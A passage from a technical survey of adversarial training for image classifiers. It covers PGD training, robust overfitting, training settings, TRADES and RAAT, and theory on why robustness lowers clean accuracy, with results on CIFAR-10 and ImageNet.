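    x′ ← clip x′ to [x − ε, x + ε], then to [0, 1]

h ← gradient of the average L(θ, x′, y) with respect to θ,
    with x′ held fixed
θ ← θ − r · (h + d · θ)
```

The label y is used to compute both the attack gradient g and the weight gradient h. The clean image only sets the centre of the permitted region, and its loss is not used in the update. Each batch takes K + 1 gradient computations instead of one, which is why there are one-step versions that need less computation. Training does not need restarts because each image gets a new random starting point each time it is used.

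The pseudocode doesn't specify how batch normalisation should work during the attack. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network by their mean and spread, which can come from either the current batch or stored averages. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the two options on six architectures in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Using stored averages during the attack raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed robust accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points in either direction.

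### The first results on CIFAR-10

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a residual network (ResNet, in which shortcuts carry values past some of the layers) and a version with layers ten times as wide. They used a budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps of 2/255. The table gives percentage accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test images.

| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
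| Narrow | Clean images | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Narrow | PGD images | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Wide | Clean images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide | PGD images | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy on attacked images from almost zero to 45.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but far from satisfactory. Attacks computed on another network were less effective. The wide network kept 64.2% accuracy on PGD images made for an independently trained copy of itself, and 86.0% on images made for a copy trained without attacks.

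Width mattered more for clean accuracy than for robust accuracy. Under PGD training, the wide network beat the narrow one by 7.9 points on clean images and 2.1 points on attacked ones. On MNIST, the smallest networks learned to classify digits when trained on clean images, but with PGD training they predicted the same digit for every image. Mądry and colleagues' explanation is that a simple boundary may separate two sets of points, but separating the small boxes around those points takes a more complicated boundary, which a small network can't represent.

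They also found that only three of the 32 filters in the first layer of a robust MNIST network did anything, and each of those compared pixels with a threshold. A pixel more than ε below the threshold has no influence, whatever the attacker does to it. This suits digits that are almost pure black and white, and it may be one reason robustness was so much easier to achieve on MNIST than on photographs. But when the researchers built such filters by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image.

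### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, a classifier's test accuracy usually keeps rising, or at least holds, after the network has fitted its training images perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found a different pattern in adversarial training, which they named robust overfitting. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate and then declined, while robust accuracy on the training images kept improving.

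The next table shows their error rates as accuracies and compares the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the end of training. The attack is PGD with a budget of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street.

| Dataset | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
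| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by 6.6 to 8.2 points, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would miss the drop. The ImageNet figures are less certain because Rice and colleagues continued training a published model instead of starting afresh, and its final robust accuracy varied by about nine points from epoch to epoch.

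The simplest remedy is to keep the best checkpoint. Choosing it by test accuracy would inflate the reported result, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and attacked those after each epoch. On an 18-layer ResNet, the checkpoint chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that scored highest on that set.

Most other remedies worked less well than early stopping. The same network, trained to the end, reached 44.8% with its best weight-decay setting, 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels) and 51.2% with cutout (which blanks out a patch of each image). Smoother learning-rate schedules smoothed the curves but lowered the peak. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, clearly beat early stopping alone.

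Nobody has fully explained the effect. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks had higher robust accuracy at their best checkpoint and, beyond a certain width, at the end of training, which is evidence against the explanation that the networks are too large for the data. The gap between best and final robust accuracy remained at every width. The decline also appears under the same attack used in training, so a weak training attack isn't the cause.

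### Choosing the settings

Pang and colleagues compared the published settings of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10 and found little agreement. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300 and the batch size from 32 to 256. They then changed one setting at a time from a common baseline, an 18-layer ResNet trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Some of their results follow.

| Change from the baseline | Clean | AutoAttack |
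|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52 | 48.51 |
| Wide ResNet with 34 layers | 86.07 | 52.19 |
| End the attack early on some images | 86.52 | 46.60 |
| Raise ε from zero over the first 10 epochs | 82.64 | 48.44 |
| Soften the labels (smoothing of 0.3) | 82.51 | 49.24 |
| Adam optimiser instead of gradient descent with momentum | 83.20 | 44.04 |

The perturbation budget used in training, ε, should match that of the attack the model has to withstand. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did as well or better against attacks with a smaller ε than the training value, but on MNIST accuracy dropped sharply when the attack's ε was slightly larger. Starting training with a smaller ε and raising it gradually made almost no difference in Pang and colleagues' runs.

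**Attack steps.** Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 now usually uses ten attack steps of size 2/255. Ending the attack early raised clean accuracy by four points but lowered robust accuracy by about one point under ten-step PGD and nearly two under AutoAttack.

**Architecture.** Using a larger network is the most dependable improvement in the table, and it raises both accuracies. Size isn't the only factor, though. DenseNet-121, which feeds each layer the outputs of many earlier ones, reached 51.58% under AutoAttack. Replacing ReLU with the smooth softplus function raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 53.58% to 54.30%, but another smooth function, GELU, lowered it to 52.21%, so removing the kinks that violate the smoothness assumption of Danskin's theorem is evidently not enough by itself.

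**Augmentation.** Standard augmentation shifts each image by up to four pixels and mirrors half of the images. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, cutout and mixup reduced the decline in robust accuracy late in training but hardly raised its peak, so there is little reason to add them when using early stopping.

**Weight decay** shrinks the weights a little at every update. Published methods used values of 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005, and few papers discussed the difference. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different value could reduce robust accuracy by more than seven points, which exceeds the gains claimed for many new methods. Networks with a smaller decay learned faster but overfitted sooner. The value 0.0005 remained best even when the researchers lowered the learning rate before overfitting began.

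**Weight averaging.** Many recent methods keep a second copy of the weights, θ̄, and update it after each training step by

θ̄ ← 0.999 θ̄ + 0.001 θ.

The copy averages over roughly the last thousand steps, or two and a half epochs of CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128, and developers deploy it instead of θ. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures in which PGD training with averaging has a clean accuracy of 83.50% and a robust accuracy of 49.89% under AutoAttack. Their own PGD training without averaging reached 82.92% and 46.74%. The second network had a slightly different design and a shorter schedule, so averaging may not account for the whole three-point difference in robust accuracy.

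**Checkpoint.** Early stopping on held-out images takes little extra work and prevents the largest drop in robustness. A common alternative is a short training schedule. Pang and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and lowered the learning rate only after epochs 100 and 105, which left little time for overfitting. They still kept the best checkpoint.

Pang and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold beyond CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues still used the same basic settings in 2026 for CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

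### TRADES

The plain recipe has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method with such a setting, called TRADES. The derivation starts with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a score f(x) whose sign is the prediction.

An attacker can succeed on an image for two reasons. Either the model already gets the clean image wrong, or it gets the clean image right but some x′ within the budget lies across the decision boundary. No image falls under both headings, so the error rates add up:

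robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a natural error of 0, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always outputs +1 is wrong half the time, but its robust error is also only 50% because no attack can change its output. Real image classes needn't be arranged like this, so the example may not explain why accuracy falls in practice.

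Error rates are counts, and counts have no useful gradient, so training needs smooth substitutes. For the natural error, ordinary cross-entropy will do. The boundary error takes one more step. If f(x) has the correct sign and f(x′) the wrong one, then the two scores have opposite signs, or f(x′) is zero. It follows that

boundary error ≤ probability that some x′ within the budget has f(x) f(x′) ≤ 0.

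The right-hand side no longer contains y, so it depends only on whether the prediction can change, not on whether it was correct. A smooth loss that is at least 1 whenever f(x) f(x′) ≤ 0 gives an upper bound that gradient descent can lower.

For many classes, Zhang and colleagues carried the idea over without a matching proof:

minimise the average of L(θ, x, y) + β max over x′ of D(p(x), p(x′)).

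Here p(x) and p(x′) are the class probabilities for the clean and the attacked image, and β is the weight of the second term (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ). Implementations usually take D to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ(x) log(pₖ(x) / pₖ(x′)), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If a two-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one, the first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 6, the total loss is about 1.46, nearly all of it from the second term.

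The attack also changes, and now searches for the x′ whose prediction differs most from the clean image's prediction, regardless of the true class. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the search has to start from a slightly altered copy. Zhang and colleagues make this copy by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

Only the first term needs a label. The second compares two predictions of the same model, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images, as later methods do. But the second term does not penalize consistent mistakes. If the model mistakes a cat for a dog on both the clean and the attacked image, the term is close to zero. A later method, MART, gives the comparison more weight on images where the model assigns the true class a low probability. It also trains on the attacked images with their labels.

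Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds another 6 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. The last step, from 3 to 5, lowers clean accuracy by about two points for every point of robust accuracy it adds. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same range of β raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. With β = 6, the usual choice today, Zhang and colleagues reached 84.92% clean and 56.61%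 robust accuracy on a wide ResNet, compared with 88.64% and 49.14% for β = 1.

Much of the gap between TRADES's 56.61% and the 47.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network under the same kind of attack came from the training schedule. The TRADES code stopped training one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate, close to the peak in robust accuracy that Rice and colleagues later described. They reached 57.7% on the same test with plain PGD training stopped at its best checkpoint, while TRADES fell to 49.4% when they let it run to the end. The original comparison also didn't separate the effect of the loss from that of other training settings. Pang and colleagues found that differences in weight decay and other details between the TRADES code and that of Rice and colleagues could shift robust accuracy by about five points.

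TRADES keeps a smaller advantage over plain PGD training when the settings match. In Wang and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.9 points higher under AutoAttack on both an 18-layer ResNet and a wide ResNet, but its clean accuracy was 3.3 and 2.1 points lower, respectively. TRADES does reliably let users control the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

### Changing the training target

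Plain PGD training teaches the model to predict the same label for every attacked version of an image, and TRADES teaches it to match its prediction on the clean image. Wang and colleagues suspect that this uniformity lowers accuracy. They first studied what they call boundary samples, training images that the model classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the budget (0.8/255) can make it misclassify. Reducing the perturbation on these images during training hardly affected robust accuracy, and using a small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation on the remaining images removed much of the robustness.

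From this they drew a new goal, robust alignment. The predicted class should stay the same under attack, but the values inside the network should be allowed to change with the image. Ideally, applying half of a perturbation would put those values halfway between their clean and fully attacked values, though the training does not optimise for this directly.

Their method, RAAT, approximates it with two changes to plain PGD training. First, it attacks boundary samples with a tenth of the usual budget. Second, it adds a second loss term that uses two randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image. RAAT attacks both copies, blends the results pixel by pixel in a random proportion, and trains the model to bring its prediction for the blend closer to its predictions for the two clean copies, blended in the same proportion. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one clean copy and 0.7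 on the other, and the proportion is half and half, the target for "cat" is 0.8 instead of 1. This term compares predictions, as in TRADES, but it applies only to images the model already classifies correctly, so it still needs labels.

The table shows results for an 18-layer ResNet, averaged over three runs. Cons-AT is an earlier method that trains the classifier to make similar predictions for two attacked copies of the same image.

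| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92 | 46.74 | 56.56 | 25.02 |
| TRADES | 79.67 | 47.62 | 55.39 | 24.51 |
| Cons-AT | 83.42 | 47.72 | 58.53 | 25.39 |
| RAAT | 83.69 | 47.94 | 58.53 | 25.65 |

RAAT improves on plain PGD training by 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and by 2.0 and 0.6 points on CIFAR-100. The two rarely rise together. RAAT beats Cons-AT by at most 0.3 points, about the same as the variation between runs, so most of the benefit may come from comparing two copies of an image rather than from the new target. On a wide ResNet, the clean accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 shrinks to 0.05 points.

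Wang and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a strong method that already uses weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76%, and robust accuracy rose from 50.72% to 51.65%, the highest of the 12 methods they compared on that network. Their method requires extra computation because it attacks two copies of each image and runs a weaker attack to find out whether the image is a boundary sample.

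## What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers that present a robust classifier usually report its clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy the same network would reach with ordinary training. Without that third figure, a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether making the network robust lowered it by two points or ten. In July 2026, Bunzel supplied the figure for 186 robust models on RobustBench.

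### Robust models against ordinary ones

Bunzel subtracted an ordinary model's accuracy from each robust model's clean accuracy, so a negative result is a loss. Choosing the ordinary model is the difficult part, and Bunzel used five references. Three came from the Papers with Code leaderboards, which collect published results: the best model, the median model, and the median of the top ten. The fourth was the best model published by the year the robust model appeared. The fifth was the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture or, where none existed, a similar one.

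The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. The last column leaves out the models for which only a similar architecture was available.

| Test | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
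| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Every average is negative, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the reference. On ImageNet, the gap to the best model is almost twice the gap to the median, because the 105 ordinary models on that leaderboard range from 38.1% to 91.0%. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has only about 20 entries, bunched near the top, so the best and median are 0.6 points apart. Matching by year changes almost nothing, because the best ordinary models date from 2020 for CIFAR and 2022 for ImageNet, and most of the robust models are compared with these or with models nearly as good.

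A company that could deploy any classifier but chooses a robust one gives up the difference in clean accuracy between that model and the best classifier. This gap overstates the effect of adversarial training because it includes the effect of using an older or smaller network. Comparing models with the same architecture gives a closer estimate, but about a quarter of the robust models on CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞) and CIFAR-100 were trained on extra images, which tends to raise clean accuracy and so hides part of the loss.

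### How far to trust the gaps

Of the 184 models with an architecture baseline, 94 are compared with a similar architecture instead of their own, and these figures are the least reliable. Many of the strongest CIFAR models use WideResNet-70-16, a very large residual network with no published ordinary accuracy, so Bunzel substituted the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10.

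Bunzel seems to have used the wrong stand-in accuracy for CIFAR-100. The most robust model there has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its stand-in. That implies a stand-in accuracy of 95.34%, which is the CIFAR-10 figure for WideResNet-40-8. A comparable network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The same mistake probably affects other models with this architecture, so the average of 13.96 points is safer than 17.47, though it covers only ten models.

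The filter for extra training data also looks unreliable. When Bunzel excluded ordinary models that had used additional data, the best ImageNet accuracy stayed at 91.0%. That record belongs to CoCa, which was trained on a huge collection of images with text. The filter relies on the leaderboard's own labels, which Bunzel warns may miss such cases.

Bunzel took all the ordinary accuracies from publications and model libraries and didn't retrain any of the networks. For ImageNet, the baselines use each architecture's original training recipe, not later recipes that make the same architecture more accurate. Robust models often benefit from newer recipes, so the true accuracy loss on ImageNet may be larger than 8.5 points.

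Experiments in which one group trained both versions of a network are a useful check. Mądry and colleagues' wide network lost 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, almost exactly the average for same-architecture comparisons. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that three sizes of XCiT, a type of transformer, reached 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% on ImageNet with ordinary training, and it puts the loss from adversarial training at about 10%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured the robust versions at 74.5%, 75.3% and 75.8%, which would make the loss six or seven points. That test used only 1,000 images, so each figure could be off by two or three points. Either way, the loss is of the same order as in the table.

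### The current records

The averages include many old and weak models. The next table shows the most robust model in each category under AutoAttack, alongside the best ordinary accuracy.

| Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 |
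| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 |

All four robust records belong to MeanSparse, a 2024 method that filters the internal values of an already trained network. RobustBench had no model newer than 2024 when Bunzel compared its models, and the leaderboard models that *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* remeasured in November 2026 also date from 2024 or earlier. A better model may exist outside the leaderboard.

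The most robust model isn't always the most accurate one. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, MixedNUTS has the highest clean accuracy of any robust model, at 95.23%. It combines the outputs of a robust and a non-robust classifier.

Clean and robust accuracy have risen together over the years. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' public model has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best robust accuracy had reached 71% by 2023, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 74%. The average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. The early models were therefore far from any limit at which one accuracy can rise only if the other falls, though whether such a limit exists is a theoretical question.

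### A problem in which the loss is unavoidable

Theorists have made two kinds of claim about how robustness affects ordinary accuracy. Some cover every possible classifier, including those nobody knows how to train. Others cover only the classifiers that a particular method finds, from a limited number of images or within a limited family of networks.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made the best-known claim of the first kind in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They invented a classification problem and proved that no classifier can achieve both high ordinary accuracy and high robustness on it. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of features. The first feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other features, say 10,000 of them, are each only weakly related to y, drawn from a normal distribution with mean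 0.03y and standard deviation 1.

A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean, 0.03y, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the mean lies three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that takes the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the first feature.

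An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can shift all 10,000 against the label at once. Each change is much smaller than the feature's natural variation, but together they move the mean of the average to −0.03y, and the classifier's accuracy drops to 0.13%.

No classifier can avoid this tradeoff. The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class. An attacked example with a correct first feature is therefore indistinguishable from a clean example of the other class with a misleading first feature, so any label the classifier assigns is wrong for one of the two.

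Counting examples turns this into a limit. Among 10,000 clean examples, 500 have a misleading first feature. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes 100 errors in total, so it misclassifies at most 100 of those 500, or 20%. Attacked examples with a correct first feature look just like them, so the classifier gets at most 20% of those 9,500 right, which is 1,900 examples. Its robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. (Errors elsewhere would help it less.) In general, if the first feature is right with probability p and the clean error is δ,

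robust accuracy ≤ δ p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a common type of linear classifier and slightly stronger weak features, ordinary training produces clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the first feature. In the example with 10,000 weak features, using only the first feature lowers clean accuracy by 4.87 points.

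This result holds for every classifier, and more data wouldn't change it. But it applies only to this invented distribution, and only if the attacker can move each weak feature by at least twice its mean. If the first feature were always right, the conflict would disappear. Neither this problem nor the striped line of Zhang and colleagues shows whether photographs involve the same conflict.

### Weak patterns in real photographs

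In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for such weak features in real datasets. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each image, and non-robust if it doesn't. In the example above, the average for the first feature is 0.90, or 0.84 under attack. For each weak feature, it is 0.03, or −0.03 under attack.

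Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so the researchers tested for them indirectly. They took a CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, say "cat". They perturbed the image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled the perturbed image "cat". They repeated this for the whole training set. To a person, the result looks like ordinary pictures with random labels, because only the perturbations connect the pictures with their new labels.

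They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images. It got 63.3% of them right, against 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the new and normally trained networks got 87.9% and 96.6%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats and help identify them.

A harder version replaced the random class with a fixed one, so that every dog was labelled "cat", for example. A network that learned from the visible content of these pictures would do badly on normal images, because that content consistently pointed to the wrong class. The CIFAR-10 network still got 43.7% of normal images right. This is stronger evidence than the result from the random version, where the perturbations could have added a little visible information about the new class, as a follow-up by Gabriel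 Goh found.

Ilyas and colleagues also generated training images that kept only what an adversarially trained network responds to. Ordinary training on these images, with no attacks, produced a classifier with good clean accuracy and a fair amount of robustness.

If ordinary networks get some of their accuracy from fragile patterns, adversarial training should lower accuracy by making those patterns unusable. This is a plausible account of current networks, but it doesn't prove that an accurate classifier needs fragile patterns, because one that made better use of the sturdy patterns might do without them. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a classification task with non-robust features in which adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier that ordinary training misses.

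Other researchers doubt that fragile patterns explain everything. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit no useful pattern, only blind spots in one network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are as useful as ordinary features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

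### Are image classes too close together?

If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog could be nearly identical, no classifier could label both correctly and also ignore small changes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this happens. For each training and test image, they found the closest training image from a different class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any single pixel value.

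| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training images | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

On CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness levels in at least one pixel. An attacker can change each pixel by only 8 levels, which is too little to make two such images identical, even if both are altered. The separation figures exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.

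Yang and colleagues used this kind of separation to prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists. It measures the distance from an image to every class and picks the nearest. A clean CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from any other. After an attack of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others, so the classifier gives the same answer, as it would for any budget below 0.106. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in image classification.

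The proof is sound, but it assumes that the classifier has access to every possible image in each class, including every cat photo anyone could take. With a finite training set, a new cat image may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any of a cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a dataset doesn't guarantee separation in the world, but argue that near-identical images from different classes are at least rare enough to be absent from the test sets.

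Separation in a sample is weaker evidence than it looks, because images with thousands of pixel values nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them. The invented problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same check, even though no accurate classifier is robust on it. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, any two from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over 60 times the attacker's 0.06. Yang and colleagues correctly reply that the classes in this problem overlap, because normal distributions extend without limit, but their measurements couldn't have detected the overlap.

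Their experiments with trained networks are more persuasive. After PGD training on CIFAR-10, a network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images and 93.45% of attacked ones. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%, while an ordinary network scored 93.81% on the clean ones. So a single network can be accurate and robust on nearly all of the 50,000 images it was trained on, but it loses accuracy on new images.

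Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to help it generalise. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10 with β = 6, clean accuracy barely changed, while robust accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32%. But with plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy. Some of the gap between training and test accuracy is probably the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described, which early stopping would have reduced. Still, a method that improves both clean and robust accuracy is hard to reconcile with the idea that these networks had reached a fixed limit.

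### How far the decision boundary has to move

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) also concerns the best possible classifiers, but does not assume that classes are separate. It compares the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class for every input and so has the highest possible clean accuracy, with the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack. Morris, Murray and Stinson prove a limit on how far apart their decision boundaries can be.

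A one-dimensional example shows how the boundary moves. Suppose that, from left to right across the original boundary, class A gets rarer three times as fast as class B gets more common. Class A examples are then more common just left of the boundary than class B examples are just right of it, so an attacker can push more A examples across. The robust classifier reduces these errors by moving its boundary to the right, by ε/2 with these slopes. Clean examples between the old and new boundaries then get the less probable label, which lowers clean accuracy.

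Morris and colleagues find that, in any number of dimensions, a perturbation budget of ε moves the boundary by at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. Reducing ε to a quarter therefore reduces the limit to a quarter in the smooth case and to a half in the case with corners. An earlier bound was proportional to ε raised to the power 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, 8/255 raised to that power is 0.999, so the earlier bound was useless for images.

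The new bound improves on the earlier one mathematically but is still of little use for photographs. In the smooth case, the constant typically grows in proportion to d. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, d times ε is about 96, whereas no two images are more than 1 apart, so the bound is informative only if the rest of the constant is below about 0.01. The result for finite training data requires at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, a number with nearly 7,000 digits. It also covers only two classes and assumes that every input could belong to either, the opposite of what Yang and colleagues assume.

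Even a small shift in the boundary can cause a large loss of accuracy if many images lie close to it. In the problem with 10,000 weak features, a typical example is only 0.03 from the averaging classifier's boundary, which is half the distance the attacker can move it.

Morris and colleagues present their work as a complement to Preetum Nakkiran's explanation, which concerns restricted families of classifiers. Nakkiran constructed a problem on which a linear classifier can't be both accurate and robust, and argued that a more complex classifier could be. Morris and colleagues describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as another result about linear classifiers, but it covers classifiers of any kind. Nakkiran's explanation fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that small networks couldn't learn to classify attacked digits. It fits less well with large modern networks, which have enough capacity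 to memorise random labels but still lose accuracy under adversarial training.

### Too few images

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, trace the loss of accuracy on clean images to limited data. They argue that people recognise both clean and attacked images, so an accurate and robust classifier exists, and that deep networks are flexible enough to represent it. The remaining question is why training on correctly labelled attacked images would make a network worse on clean ones, when one would expect extra correct examples to help.

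Their smallest example shows how extra examples can do harm. The task is to learn a rule that multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds the results. The true weights are (1, 0, 1). There are many more possible rules than examples, so training has to choose among those that fit, and it picks the one with the smallest weights. (Gradient descent does this in linear models when it starts from zero.)

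1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the correct answer 1. The smallest weights that fit are (0, 0, 1). The first weight is too low by 1, and the others are right.
2. A second example, (1, 1, 0), also has the correct answer 1. The smallest weights that fit both are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5.
3. Suppose that in the test data the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, both with mean zero and independent of each other. The average squared error was 1² × 1 = 1 before the extra example. It is now 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.75.

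The extra example was correct, but it made the predictions worse. It fixed the sum of the first two weights, and training split that sum equally between them because an equal split keeps the weights smallest overall. This gave the wrong weight to the input that varies most. A third example, (1, −1, 0) with the answer 1, would determine all the weights and bring the error to zero.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved a general formula for when extra examples help or hurt accuracy in linear regression. Extra examples can't hurt if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the training data cover every direction. A large loss of accuracy is possible only if the true rule is more complex than the rule that ordinary training finds. They also proved that self-training, which uses unlabelled examples, removes the loss of accuracy in this linear setting.

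Theorems about linear regression may not apply to deep networks, but if the explanation holds for them too, the loss in ordinary accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with training sets of different sizes and found that it did.

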